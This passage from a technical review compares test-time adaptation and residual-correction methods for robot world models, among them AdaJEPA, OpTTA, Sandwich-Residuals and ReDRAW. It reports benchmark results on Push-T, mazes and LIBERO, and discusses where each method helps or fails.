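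The replanning schedule determines how many updates the model gets. Under the LeWorldModel schedule, an updated model would affect only one later plan per episode, but AdaJEPA's main Push-T tests allow up to 30 replans. AdaJEPA's success kept rising over those replans, while the frozen model's often levelled off early.

### Which changes AdaJEPA repaired

Wang and colleagues trained their own models for most of these tests, with a small image encoder and a transformer predictor. Each result averages three sets of 50 episodes.

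AdaJEPA trained a model on blocks shaped like a T, an L, a Z and a plus sign, then tested it on those and on three new shapes: an I, a smaller T and a square. The tests included only trajectories with at least one contact. Its method nearly doubled the success rate on the new shapes and raised it by more than 20 points on the familiar ones. The paper attributes the gain on familiar shapes to the model specialising in the shape in front of it. Updating the predictor alone worked about as well as updating the encoder too, so the encoder seems to have handled the new outlines reasonably well, with most of the error in predicting how the block moves.

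AdaJEPA brought clear gains under blur, noise and dim light. Updating only the predictor worked less well here, as one would expect when the encoder fails first.

Updating the model between actions brought modest gains when the moving block or the fixed T on the canvas was red. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model uses colour to tell the two apart, and that fixing this would take more varied training images or an explicit penalty for relying on colour. The blind spot in the loss may also contribute, because the red block is red in every frame.

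**Maze layouts and physics.** A navigation model was trained on 25 maze layouts and tested on five new ones. In a separate maze, either the agent was made five times lighter, so the same force moved it faster, or the damping was raised twentyfold, so it lost speed faster. The table gives planning success rates in percent.

| Setting | Planner | Frozen | Last predictor block and encoder stage updated | First predictor block and last encoder stage updated |
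|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar physics | Gradient descent | 82.7 | 83.3 | 84.0 |
| Familiar physics | Cross-entropy method | 84.0 | 83.3 | 84.0 |
| Lighter agent | Gradient descent | 77.3 | 80.0 | 82.0 |
| Lighter agent | Cross-entropy method | 82.0 | 86.7 | 82.7 |
| More damping | Gradient descent | 77.3 | 77.3 | 78.7 |
| More damping | Cross-entropy method | 76.0 | 78.7 | 82.0 |
| New layouts | Gradient descent | 53.3 | 66.0 | 78.7 |
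| New layouts | Cross-entropy method | 49.3 | 55.3 | 70.7 |

On new layouts, updating the first predictor block instead of the last roughly doubled the gain from adapting with one planner and more than tripled it with the other. Wang and colleagues think this is because the first block is closest to the latent state and the action. They conclude that the best layers to update depend on the environment, which makes them hard to choose before seeing any results.

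In the tests with changed physics, the frozen model lost only 2 to 8 points, so updating it had little to fix. The model receives three past frames, and Wang and colleagues suggest that it may infer the new dynamics from the agent's recent motion. A heavier Push-T block would be a harder test, because frames from before the first contact don't show its weight. The friction example above is therefore the case where the method makes the most sense in theory, but the experiments provide little evidence about it.

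### What the decoded rollouts show

Wang and colleagues trained a decoder on the original latent states and used it to draw the adapted model's rollouts. The images were still sensible, so the updates had not scrambled the latent space. But they kept the content of the training scenes. The red block came out grey, and a square was drawn as a similar shape from the training set. The planning success rate improved even so.

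In the paper's interpretation, AdaJEPA adjusts the model's predictions while the latent states stay close to those from training, and doesn't teach the model what a red block or a square looks like. This fits the results across shifts, where gains were large if a familiar shape could stand in for the real one and small if the model needed a distinction it had never learned. The grey block is weak evidence for this interpretation, though, since the decoder may have lost the colour.

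### Adaptation also helps on familiar scenes

Wang and colleagues also varied the amount of training data for the shape experiment. The table gives success rates in percent for two models that were each trained on 16,000 trajectories in total.

| Training shapes | Seen shapes, frozen | Seen shapes, adapted | Unseen shapes, frozen | Unseen shapes, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 44 | 77 | 29 | 46 |
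| Four | 51 | 81 | 36 | 52 |

Adaptation improved results by 30 points or more on seen shapes but only 16 or 17 on unseen ones, so the gap between them grew. Across all amounts of data, the average gain was more than 30 points on seen shapes and more than 15 on unseen ones.

A good part of AdaJEPA's benefit comes from improving a weak model on whatever scene it faces, including familiar ones. The smallest model, trained on 1,000 trajectories of one shape, went from 28.1% to 60.8% on that shape, beating the best frozen model in the experiment, which reached 54% with 64 times as much data. AdaJEPA added much less to stronger models on ordinary Push-T. DINO-WM rose from 86.7% to 90.0% with the cross-entropy method, and none of the three models tested there gained more than 7.3 points with either planner.

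For someone running a robot in a new room, it hardly matters whether adaptation helps by correcting for the unfamiliar scene or by improving the model in general. Showing that adaptation corrects for unfamiliarity requires a comparison with the adapted model in the familiar setting. The update adds a negligible 0.01 to 0.03 seconds per replan.

### Why fitting the executed actions can mislead a planner

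The agent observes only the outcomes of actions it chose, and it chose them using a model that may be wrong. For example, suppose a robot can push a block in two ways. Push A actually moves the block 0.6 toward the goal and push B moves it 1.0, but the model predicts 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B.

The planner picks A. The block moves 0.6, and after a few updates the model predicts exactly 0.6 for A. Its prediction for B is still 0.5, so the planner picks A again. The prediction error on the agent's own experience is now zero, and the planner will never try B, even though B is better.

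Control theorists described this problem in the 1970s. The model fits all the data the agent collects, but the agent used the model to choose the actions that produced those data. Jia and colleagues studied a related mismatch between prediction error and planning success, in which errors matter only if they change how candidate plans compare. Here the important error is about an action the agent never takes, so it doesn't affect the loss.

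### Adding the planner's cost to the update

Mete, Kalathil and Kumar (2026), in *Adapt for Planning, Not Just Prediction*, propose a remedy called OpTTA (optimistic test-time adaptation), published in October 2026. It adapts an idea from a 1982 paper by Kumar and Becker on adaptive control, which is to favour models in which the goal looks reachable, provided they still fit the observations. OpTTA keeps the AdaJEPA loop and adds a term to the loss:

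$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \alpha_k\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{plan}}$$

The first term is AdaJEPA's prediction error. The second is the average distance to the goal when the model rolls out the 200 action sequences from the last round of the planner's search. The search reduces this distance by changing the actions, while the update keeps the actions fixed and changes the predictor's weights so that the model predicts the same actions will end closer to the goal.

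In the example, this term raises the prediction for push B. Suppose it adds 0.05 per update while the observed outcomes hold the prediction for A near 0.6. After three updates the model predicts 0.65 for B, and the planner tries it. The block moves 1.0, and from then on the prediction error raises the prediction for B toward that value. If B had turned out to be useless, the robot would have wasted a push and the prediction error would have lowered the prediction again. On a real robot, a wasted push can also break something. All of these tests ran in simulation, where a bad push does no damage.

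The weight $\alpha_k$ keeps the optimism in proportion. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

$$\alpha_k = \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{k}{K}}\;\frac{\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}\|}{\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{plan}}\|}$$

where $k$ counts the replans so far, $K = 30$ is the maximum and $\rho = 1$. At the first replan the planning term has no influence, and halfway through the episode its gradient is about 71% as long as that of the prediction error. The planning term never changes the encoder. Otherwise the update could probably lower the cost by encoding every image like the goal.

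Mete and colleagues tested OpTTA on three kinds of world model: LeWorldModel, DINO-WM and the temporal straightening design that Wang and colleagues used, which encourages latent states to move in straighter lines. They corrupted the images by blurring, darkening or shifting them, adding pixel noise, or changing the hue, contrast or gamma (the brightness of mid-tones). The table gives success rates (%) after 30 replans with only the predictor adapted.

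| Model and task | Change | Frozen | AdaJEPA | OpTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel, Push-T | Visual corruptions | 58.5 | 62.4 | 68.5 |
| LeWorldModel, Reacher | Visual corruptions | 52.8 | 60.3 | 70.8 |
| LeWorldModel, TwoRoom | Visual corruptions | 61.0 | 57.6 | 57.2 |
| Temporal straightening, Push-T | Visual corruptions | 47.8 | 58.3 | 74.0 |
| DINO-WM, Push-T | Visual corruptions | 45.3 | 57.1 | 58.8 |
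| Temporal straightening, Push-T | Pusher, block or fixed T turned red | 38.1 | 40.8 | 55.2 |
| Temporal straightening, Push-T | New shapes | 34.7 | 55.2 | 58.3 |
| Temporal straightening, maze | Lighter agent or more damping | 85.6 | 87.6 | 89.2 |

Averaged over the eight rows, OpTTA gained 13.5 points over the frozen model and AdaJEPA gained 6.9. When the encoder was adapted as well, which excludes DINO-WM, the gains were 13.5 and 7.5 points respectively. The added term helped most with temporal straightening under visual corruption and on the recoloured scenes. It made little difference with DINO-WM, with new shapes or in the maze.

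As in the shape experiment, much of the gain also appears without any shift. On Push-T, OpTTA raised temporal straightening by 23.2 points on clean images, from 68.4% to 91.6%, and by 26.1 points on visually corrupted ones. LeWorldModel gained 12.0 points on clean images and 10.0 on corrupted ones, so the gap between the two grew slightly, from 21.5 to 23.5 points. DINO-WM is a better example of repair, since its gap shrank from 31.4 to 22.5 points.

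**Red moving blocks remain a problem.** Adapting both the predictor and the encoder raised success with a red pusher from 53.6% for the frozen model to 77.6% with AdaJEPA and 87.6% with OpTTA. With a red fixed T, OpTTA raised success from 44.8% to 61.6%. But with a red moving block, success was 16.0% for the frozen model and 15.6% with OpTTA. AdaJEPA gained 24 points on the red pusher but only 6.4 on average over the three recolourings, so it lost an average of about 2.4 points on the other two. For a recoloured block, repainting the image before encoding it looks like the better first step.

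### How much of the gain comes from optimism

When Mete and colleagues reversed the sign of the planning term, so that the update made the goal look harder to reach, the success rate fell below AdaJEPA's on both tasks they tried. On a darkened Push-T scene, the reversed version succeeded 32.7% of the time, compared with 44.7% for AdaJEPA and 76.0% for OpTTA. This is good evidence that the sign of the planning term matters.

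In the same experiments, the comparison also depended on which layers the update changed. On that darkened scene, AdaJEPA reached 44.7% when it updated the last predictor block, the default, and 68.7% when it updated the first. OpTTA reached 76.0% with the last block and 72.7% with the first. Updating the first block instead of the last removed at least three quarters of the gap between the methods. On Reacher, where a simulated arm has to reach a target pose, the choice of block mattered little for either method. OpTTA may therefore be worth using mainly because it is less sensitive to the choice of block, which the user can't make well in advance.

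Success also depends on the number of candidate plans in the added term. When the term included only the best-scoring plan, success on the darkened scene dropped to 58.7%, and success on a darkened version of Reacher fell below AdaJEPA's. This may be because a model that comes to predict better outcomes for one plan learns little about the alternatives.

Mete and colleagues also tested their explanation for why OpTTA works, which implies that the adapted model should be more accurate on good actions the agent hasn't taken. They measured its prediction error on a recorded trajectory that reaches the goal. The error was lower than AdaJEPA's on Reacher but similar on Push-T, even though OpTTA solved more episodes there. OpTTA did not consistently fit the agent's own transitions better on either task. These results support the explanation on Reacher but leave the source of the gain on Push-T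 unclear.

The extra computation is small for compact models. With LeWorldModel, one replan took 118 milliseconds with the frozen model, 141 with AdaJEPA and 163 with OpTTA. With DINO-WM, replanning time rose from about 3.0 to 5.2 seconds, because rolling out 200 candidates again with a large latent state takes a lot of computation. Using only the 30 best candidates cut this to 3.3 seconds but lowered success on Reacher from 75.3% to 70.7%.

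### A task where adaptation hurt

In TwoRoom, a two-room navigation task with a door, both methods did worse than no adaptation. Under visual corruptions, LeWorldModel's success rate fell from 61.0% to 57.6% with AdaJEPA and to 57.2% with OpTTA. When the encoder was adapted too, the success rate was 57.1% with AdaJEPA and 58.4% with OpTTA. Blur was the worst case, where AdaJEPA with an adapted encoder lost 9.3 points. On clean images, both methods ended slightly below the frozen model's 93.6%.

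Mete and colleagues call this a failure mode but don't identify a cause. They list it as an open question, along with how the best layers to update differ from task to task.

The shared-weights problem may be one cause. Most of the agent's transitions in TwoRoom are movements through open space, so the buffer rarely contains a collision with a wall or a passage through the door. Updates that fit the open-space movements could shift the predictions at the door, where accuracy matters most. OpTTA also has a planning term that rewards a model in which more plans end near the goal, and a model that lets the agent pass through walls would score very well. But the planning term can't be the main cause, because AdaJEPA lost about as much without it. Nam and colleagues also found that lower prediction error can go with worse planning in a two-room task, so the problem may be the planner's cost function,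 which updating the predictor would not fix. Comparing the model's predictions at the wall and the door before and after each update would help separate these explanations.

Adaptation is therefore not always safe to leave on. A cautious user could run some episodes in the new setting with the frozen model and some with the adapted one, and keep adaptation only if it improves results by more than chance would explain.

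### The same idea in larger robot models

Several groups apply the idea to larger networks that both predict future images and choose the robot's actions. These networks are, or resemble, vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Most of them have no planner that searches through the world model's predictions, so an update that improves the predictions helps the robot act only indirectly, through weights or features that prediction and action share.

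**AdaWorldPolicy** (Yuan, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest method to AdaJEPA. It connects a two-billion-parameter video model to a smaller network that produces actions. The robot executes the actions, the model predicts the resulting images, and the difference between the predicted and real images drives two small gradient steps. These steps update only low-rank adaptation (LoRA) matrices. LoRA keeps a trained weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, $W + BA$, so only $B$ and $A$ change. These matrices make up less than 0.1% of the parameters, and updating them slows the system down by about 5%.

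Yuan and colleagues tested the updates on altered versions of Push-T, measuring how much the block's final position overlapped with the goal, where 1 is a perfect match. A new background texture lowered the overlap from 0.97 to 0.47, and the updates raised it to 0.51. Random lighting lowered it to 0.71, and the updates raised it to 0.77. Random colours lowered it to 0.61, and the updates raised it to 0.66. The updates recovered between 8% and 23% of the overlap lost to each change.

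They also tested a real robot arm that sweeps up beans, packs eggs, pours water and wipes a whiteboard. A force sensor on the wrist provided a second prediction error to learn from. Average success in the familiar setting was 72.5% without updates and 76.3% with them, and success at pouring with a different object rose from 80% to 90%. Unlike AdaJEPA, the system didn't restore its weights after every attempt. It kept learning over the first 15 attempts, then froze the adapted weights for the other 15, and the reported rate covers all 30. Keeping the weights between attempts gives the updates more time to work, but it also carries harmful updates over to later attempts.

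**T3VF** (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Test-Time Training for Visual Foresight Vision-Language-Action Models*) works with models that first predict the image the robot should reach and then produce actions to get there. It compares the predicted image with the real one a fixed number of steps later. A mismatch is harder to interpret than in AdaJEPA, whose prediction takes the executed action as an input. If the arm misses a cup, the predicted image of the arm holding the cup may have been a good target that the action failed to reach.

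Park and colleagues therefore have the model propose several actions at each step and measure how much the actions vary. If the actions agree, the team assumes that a large image error comes from the prediction and uses that error to update the model. If the actions differ, the team skips the update. The cut-off adjusts to the variation over recent steps, because a fixed cut-off gave slightly worse results than no updates on the perturbation they examined (28.6% against 29.0%), while the adjustable one reached 31.8%. The update changes only the query tokens, a small set of learned inputs through which the model produces its prediction. An episode takes about 1.3 times as long.

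Park and colleagues tested T3VF on LIBERO-Plus, which alters a set of simulated household tasks in seven ways, including the camera, the lighting and the robot's starting pose. T3VF raised the average success rate from 49.3% to 52.1% for a model already fine-tuned on such alterations, but only from 39.8% to 40.3% for a model that had never trained on them, which is the relevant case for an unfamiliar scene. The researchers suggest that a model with no experience of the alterations can learn less from its errors, and they present T3VF as a lightweight mitigation.

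**WorldAgen** (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the robot act randomly in the new environment before it starts the task, records what happens, and trains LoRA matrices in the part of the network that prediction and action share. The separate part that outputs actions stays frozen. This takes about eight minutes per task on the CALVIN benchmark and two minutes per scene on LIBERO, on one graphics card. Random exploration could keep the model from learning only from the actions the planner tends to choose. But it is also a small data collection followed by a small training run, so it only loosely counts as "without retraining". Letting a real arm move randomly among real objects would need precautions.

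In CALVIN, a simulated arm has to complete five instructions in a row, and the score is the average number it completes. WorldAgen's score rose from 3.87 to 3.93. On the ten LIBERO tasks, average success rose from 75.5% to 79.0%. Most of that gain came from two tasks, which improved by 25 and 15 percentage points, while one task lost 10 and six didn't change.

**AdaPower** doesn't learn from outcomes at all. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *AdaPower*, insert new layers into a frozen video model and train them on 2,000 robot trajectories. During use, part of each new layer keeps adjusting itself with the loss

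$$\ell(W) = \|f(W;\,\Theta_K v) - \Theta_V v\|^2$$

Here $v$ is a feature of the video the model is processing, and $\Theta_K$ and $\Theta_V$ are fixed projections from the earlier training. The layer learns to rebuild one compressed view of the feature from another. Because this needs no executed action, the model can adapt before the robot moves, but it also can't learn from a push that a block is heavier than it looks.

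As in DREAMSTEER, a separate network ranks the video model's predictions of what a policy's proposed actions would do. On ten LIBERO tasks absent from the training data, the full system succeeded in 41.5% of attempts, compared with 0.5% for the policy alone. The same setup without the self-adjusting layers reached 38.0%, so adaptation added only 3.5 points, or seven more successes in 200 attempts.

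| Method | What changes during use | Test | Without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaWorldPolicy | LoRA matrices in the first four layers of each network | Push-T, new texture (overlap) | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| AdaWorldPolicy | Same | Push-T, random lighting (overlap) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| AdaWorldPolicy | Same | CALVIN, new environment (tasks in a row) | 3.51 | 3.54 |
| T3VF | Query tokens | LIBERO-Plus, after training on alterations | 49.3% | 52.1% |
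| T3VF | Same | LIBERO-Plus, no such training | 39.8% | 40.3% |
| WorldAgen | LoRA matrices in the shared network | CALVIN (tasks in a row) | 3.87 | 3.93 |
| WorldAgen | Same | LIBERO | 75.5% | 79.0% |
| AdaPower | Part of the added layers | LIBERO, unseen tasks | 38.0% | 41.5% |

These gains are much smaller than those of AdaJEPA and OpTTA on Push-T. The tasks and base models differ too much for a direct comparison, but some of the difference probably comes from how each system uses its predictions. AdaJEPA's planner compares hundreds of predicted futures at every step, so a corrected predictor changes the next action immediately. In AdaWorldPolicy, T3VF and WorldAgen, a better prediction can affect the action only through shared parts of the network, and nothing in the update checks that it does. Adding a planner to one of these models would test this explanation.

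## Learning small corrections around a frozen model

Instead of updating a model's trained weights, a repair can leave them all alone and learn only how the predictions miss. The repaired predictor is then

$$\tilde f(z,a) = f(z,a) + r(z,a)$$

where $f$ is the frozen predictor and $r$ is the correction. The simplest version of $r$ is a single measured miss, and larger ones are small networks that take the state and the action as input.

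### Adding the last miss to the next prediction

Balestriero, Varaku and LeCun (2026), in *Counterfactual World Models*, a preprint from November 2026, study the simplest version. Their example is a boat in a hidden current, and HeadTopics' *Counterfactual World Models Enable Zero-Shot Physics Inference for Robots* gives Balestriero's account of it with numbers. The model predicts where the boat will end up if it steers left, but the boat lands two metres further downstream. To estimate where it would have landed if it had steered right, take the model's prediction for steering right and add the same two metres:

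$$\hat z_{t+1}(a') = f(z_t, a') + \big[z_{t+1} - f(z_t, a_t)\big]$$

The bracket is the prediction error for the action $a_t$ that the boat took, and $a'$ is the alternative action. The rule needs two calls to the predictor and no training.

More training data can't replace the rule, because each recording shows only one action under one current. Suppose that half of all trips drift one metre upstream and half drift one metre downstream, whichever way the boat steers. In one possible river, a boat that steered left and drifted downstream would also have drifted downstream if it had steered right. In another, it would have drifted upstream. Both rivers produce the same recordings, so the model can't learn from them which river it is in. Adding the miss assumes it is in the first.

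### Why the rule works over short steps

The justification comes from physics. If the action and the disturbance act as separate forces, each moves the boat roughly in proportion to the elapsed time. Steering affects the drift only by taking the boat to a place where the current is different, and this takes time to matter.

In an invented example, the boat moves left or right at 1 metre per second. The current pushes it downstream at 1 metre per second at its starting point, and is 0.2 metres per second faster for each metre to the right and slower for each metre to the left. On other days the current runs upstream, so the model predicts no drift on average. After $h$ seconds, the boat has drifted $h - 0.1h^2$ metres if it steers left and $h + 0.1h^2$ metres if it steers right. The rule uses the left-hand drift for both, so its prediction for steering right is wrong by $0.2h^2$ metres.

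| Duration | Observed drift, steering left | True drift, steering right | Error of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.475 m | 0.525 m | 0.05 m |
| 1 s | 0.90 m | 1.10 m | 0.20 m |
| 2 s | 1.60 m | 2.40 m | 0.80 m |
| 4 s | 2.40 m | 5.60 m | 3.20 m |

A step eight times as long makes the error 64 times as large, while the true drift grows only about elevenfold. Balestriero and colleagues prove that, for smooth systems with separate forces, the share of the disturbance's variance that the rule gets wrong shrinks with the square of the step's duration as steps get shorter. They also prove that no other method with the same information has a meaningfully smaller worst-case error over short steps.

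Longer steps don't always make the rule less accurate. In a simulated robot hand whose motors drive each joint to a set position, its accuracy improved as the step grew from 0.04 to 0.32 seconds. By 0.32 seconds the joints had settled, and the fault had become a fixed offset.

The rule fails when the disturbance scales the action instead of adding to it. In the earlier friction example, a push of size 1 moves the block by 0.6 instead of the predicted 1, so the miss is −0.4. For a push of 2, adding the miss gives 1.6, which is closer to the true 1.2 than the original prediction of 2. For a push of 1 in the opposite direction, it gives −1.4 instead of the true −0.6, doubling the original error. A stickier or heavier block therefore needs a correction that depends on the action.

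### What the experiments found

Balestriero and colleagues trained predictors on features from frozen image encoders, using 8,000 simulated episodes per task. A random hidden disturbance, such as a miscalibrated joint, affected every step. To test the rule, they re-simulated a step with the same start and disturbance but a different action. The table gives the percentage of variation in the true outcomes that each method explained ($R^2$), using features from a masked autoencoder, an encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of images. The "best possible" column is a reference computed from the exact simulator without information about which disturbance occurred.

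| Task | Predictor alone | Best possible without the outcome | Predictor plus the miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand | 38.1 | 49.1 | 85.6 |
| Ball in a cup | 41.6 | 51.1 | 94.2 |
| Robot arm reaching | 44.8 | 50.0 | 95.7 |
| Carrying liquid | 42.1 | 50.6 | 94.8 |
| Underwater vehicle | 31.1 | 51.8 | 73.6 |

The researchers set the disturbances to account for about half of the variation, so the reference stays near 50%. The rule would help less with smaller disturbances. On the underwater vehicle, the predictor's training data limited the result, and training on 16 times as many episodes raised it to 93.5%.

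These figures come from adding the miss to physical quantities, such as joint angles, which a small extra network reads from the latent state after training on true positions. Adding the miss directly to the latent state needs no such labels and still explained 73% to 94% on the first four tasks across three encoders. On the underwater vehicle it did about as well as the reference. Adding the miss to raw pixels failed completely, leaving a dark imprint and a blurred copy of the boat instead of moving it, so the rule doesn't suit a model that predicts images directly.

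The rule of adding the miss also fails under contact. For the speed and rotation of the Push-T block, it explained between −44% and 6% of the variation, even with exact averages from the simulator, while the reference without the outcome explained 20% to 39%. When a fault scaled the robot hand's commands, the rule explained 11% or less, compared with about 41% for the predictor alone.

The rule is most useful for a second attempt under the same conditions. After one observed step, a planner that used the miss found an action that would have reached the goal in 35% to 69% of cases, compared with 9% to 25% for the same planner without the miss. But the simulator could restore the exact starting state and disturbance, which a real robot usually can't do.

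For a robot in a new room, it matters more whether the miss helps with the next step. When the same fault persisted over three consecutive steps, the rule raised success rates from 4–25% to 11–51%. It made little difference when the disturbance changed at every step, and it lowered success by 4 to 15 percentage points when there was no disturbance. The predictors had trained on the same kinds of disturbance, so these tests cover familiar conditions more than unfamiliar scenes.

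### Sandwich-Residuals: corrections on both sides of the predictor

A correction that has to work for many different pushes needs to depend on the state and the action. Soni, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Sandwich-Residuals*, place small trainable modules before and after the frozen predictor. For the AdaJEPA models, one prediction works like this:

1. The frozen encoders turn the image into 384 numbers, and the action and the robot's own state into 10 numbers each.
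2. A linear map with 210 numbers adjusts the action, based on the action itself and the robot's state.
3. A small network with 49,600 numbers adjusts the image's latent state.
4. The frozen predictor runs on the adjusted inputs.
5. A second network of the same size adjusts the predicted latent state, and a linear map with 110 numbers adjusts the predicted robot state.
6. The adjusted prediction goes into the next step of the rollout and into the planner's cost.

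The network in step 3 adjusts the encoding of every image, including the goal image, so the planner compares predictions and goals in the same form.

The action correction takes the robot's state as input so that the same command can need a different correction in different states. If $u$ is the encoded action and $p$ the encoded robot state, the adjusted action is

$$\tilde u = u + A\,u + B\,p + c$$

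where the modules learn $A$, $B$ and $c$. The term $A\,u$ can scale or even reverse a command, which the simple rule can't do. The term $B\,p$ suits extra drag, for example, because drag works like a force that grows with speed. But the map only adds these terms. It can't learn that a command is weaker in one part of the room than in another.

The linear maps start at zero and the last layers of the networks start with tiny random values, so at the beginning of an episode the model predicts almost exactly what the frozen one does. After each executed chunk of actions, the method takes one gradient step on AdaJEPA's loss, and like AdaJEPA it resets at the start of each episode. It trains 99,520 parameters, compared with AdaJEPA's 3.66 million in the pushing tasks and 9.93 million in the mazes. It isn't proportionally faster, because the gradients for the input-side modules must still pass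 through the whole frozen predictor.

### Results on 28 changed conditions

Soni and colleagues used AdaJEPA's released models to test 21 single conditions, including two with no change, and 7 combinations, with 250 episodes each. The table gives success rates in percent, and its last row averages their results for the combined changes.

| Condition | Frozen | AdaJEPA, last block | AdaJEPA, first block | Sandwich-Residuals |
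|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, no change | 80.8 | 86.0 | 84.0 | 81.2 |
| Maze, blurred image | 83.2 | 83.2 | 84.0 | 83.2 |
| Maze, agent five times lighter | 90.0 | 86.4 | 88.0 | 88.4 |
| Maze, agent ten times heavier | 38.0 | 39.6 | 42.8 | 40.4 |
| Maze, damping ×50 | 46.4 | 52.0 | 59.2 | 66.0 |
| Unseen maze layouts | 45.6 | 53.6 | 62.8 | 63.2 |
| Push-T, no change | 62.0 | 75.6 | 82.4 | 77.6 |
| Push-T, blurred image | 50.4 | 69.2 | 82.8 | 72.8 |
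| Push-T, red block | 14.0 | 11.2 | 10.0 | 12.8 |
| Push-T, pusher's controller gain doubled | 53.2 | 80.8 | 91.2 | 88.4 |
| Average of 21 single conditions | 49.2 | 63.4 | 68.2 | 65.0 |
| Average of 7 combined changes | 34.5 | 57.8 | 65.2 | 66.0 |

Sandwich-Residuals reached 1.3 times the frozen model's success rate on the single conditions and 1.9 times on the combined ones. The ratio is higher on the combined conditions because the frozen model succeeded less often there, while Sandwich-Residuals succeeded about as often in both sets. The choice of combinations also helped, since five of the seven include the doubled controller gain, the single condition with the largest improvement.

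Where the frozen model was already good, there was little to gain. In the maze, success rose by 0.4 points under the original conditions, stayed the same under blur and fell by 1.6 points with a lighter agent. These differences are well within the variation between runs. Corrections didn't always help where the frozen model was weak either, as with the heavier agent and the red block. The heavier agent may need more time than the episode allows, in which case no correction to the model would help.

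As with AdaJEPA, part of the benefit is not specific to unfamiliar scenes. The method gained 15.6 points on ordinary Push-T. In the test with several block shapes, it gained an average of 29 points on the four shapes from training and 17 on the three new ones.

The best AdaJEPA variant was still 3.2 points ahead of Sandwich-Residuals on single conditions. The two tied when the physics changed, but AdaJEPA led by about 4 points on the other conditions, which were mostly changes in appearance or shape. Soni and colleagues attribute this to the encoder, since a later correction can't fully recover information that the encoder has distorted or lost. Sandwich-Residuals has the advantage that the user doesn't have to choose a block, a choice that made a difference of 4.8 points for AdaJEPA here.

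Soni and colleagues also removed the modules one group at a time. In the maze with blur and extra damping, removing the modules after the predictor lowered success the most, from 65.6% to 56.4%. Removing the action correction lowered it by only 2 points, although they designed that correction for changes like extra damping. On Push-T with blur and the doubled controller gain, removing the action correction's 210 numbers lowered success from 87.6% to 77.6%. They never removed the robot-state input alone, so its contribution is unclear.

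### A test with a robot arm

In the last experiment, a simulated arm had to move a cube to a target position. Soni and colleagues trained DINO-WM on 2,000 episodes of this task and tested it under dimmer light, with the camera turned 10 degrees, and with the arm's position gain halved. The model receives no readings of the arm's state, so the action correction depended only on the action.

| Condition | Frozen | AdaJEPA, last block | AdaJEPA, first block | Sandwich-Residuals |
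|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 62.7 | 60.7 | 64.0 | 60.7 |
| Dimmer light | 58.7 | 60.0 | 58.7 | 61.3 |
| Camera turned | 54.0 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 56.0 |
| Arm gain halved | 59.3 | 59.3 | 57.3 | 62.0 |

Sandwich-Residuals was the only method that improved on the frozen model in all three changed settings, though by just 2 to 3 points. Its average gain over all four conditions was 1.3 points with a standard error of 1.5, which is hard to distinguish from zero. The changes had lowered the frozen model's success by at most 9 points, so there was little to repair. The test shows that the method can run on a large patch-based model, but doesn't yet show that it improves the model's performance.

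### Learning the correction from a recording

Sandwich-Residuals learns from five transitions at a time. ReDRAW, the method in *Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals* (Lanier, Kim and colleagues, 2025), instead collects a small dataset in the new setting before learning the correction. It trains a world model in simulation, freezes it, and fits one small network to the difference between the frozen model's predictions and the recorded outcomes.

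The latent state in this model consists of 256 separate choices among four options. For each choice, the frozen predictor outputs four scores, and the correction network adds a number to each before they are converted into probabilities. With only two options, scores of 2 and 0 would give probabilities of 88% and 12%. Adding −3 and +3 changes them to 2% and 98%. A small correction network can therefore reverse predictions that don't match the recordings and leave the others nearly unchanged.

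ReDRAW trains a policy inside the corrected model rather than planning with it. It uses the reward predictor from simulation, so the new recordings need no reward labels. ReDRAW is a borderline case of repair without retraining, because the world model stays frozen but the policy needs a long training run. In the simulated experiments, training lasted one to three days.

In simulation, Lanier and colleagues used 40,000 steps of expert behaviour from each of four changed tasks. One task added a constant wind, another added a constant torque, and the other two reversed the effect of every action. Fine-tuning the model on the same data sometimes helped at first but always ended in overfitting, while ReDRAW kept its performance over 3 million updates. A new predictor as small as the correction network also did worse than ReDRAW, even when it received the frozen model's predictions as input. ReDRAW's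 advantage therefore seems to depend on adding to the old prediction, not only on the network's small size.

With 10,000 recorded steps instead of 40,000, ReDRAW could overfit too. Recordings of random actions were enough only in some tasks, so the data still has to suit the task.

Lanier and colleagues also tested ReDRAW on a small wheeled robot that follows a lane. They recorded about 17 minutes of human driving that mixed skilled driving with random safe actions. When they reversed the robot's controls, ReDRAW was the only method that completed laps. With normal controls, the robot could already drive around the track without the correction but strayed far from the lane centre, and the correction kept it closer. They handled the difference between simulated and real images separately, by varying the training images, since the correction covers only the dynamics.

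| | Adding the miss | Sandwich-Residuals | ReDRAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained numbers | None | 99,520 | Roughly half a million |
| Data from the new setting | One transition | The latest five transitions | 10,000 to 40,000 steps |
| Correction depends on | Nothing | State and action | State and action |
| Lasts for | The next prediction | One episode | As long as the setting stays the same |

The half million for ReDRAW is an estimate from the layer sizes that Lanier and colleagues list.

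### What a small correction can and cannot express

All three methods rely on the frozen model's errors being consistent. A current, a steady wind, extra drag, a miscalibrated joint and reversed controls each shift the outcome according to a simple rule, which the methods can learn from a few examples. Lanier and colleagues suspect that only "conceptually simple changes" are learnable from so little data.

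A correction can't restore a distinction that the encoder has removed. If two different scenes have the same latent state $z$, then $f(z,a) + r(z,a)$ is the same for both, whatever $r$ has learned, and at best it predicts the average of their next states. Something like this may explain why no method repaired the predictions for the red block on Push-T.

An unfamiliar object, such as the cup on the Push-T canvas, causes a different problem because the correction can't learn what a collision does before the first one happens. Afterwards, the five recent transitions show that the pusher moved less than predicted. A small correction may then predict weaker pushes everywhere, even though the cup blocks the pusher in only one place. Painting the cup out of the image and checking plans for collisions handles this case better.

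The improvement on unseen mazes is probably consistent with this, even though new walls are also obstacles. The model had trained on many layouts and receives a picture of the new one, so it had probably already learned that walls stop the agent and needed only an adjustment. The corrections are limited more by data than by network size. The networks in Sandwich-Residuals are large enough, in principle, to represent fairly complicated corrections, but an episode in these tests allows at most 20 updates.

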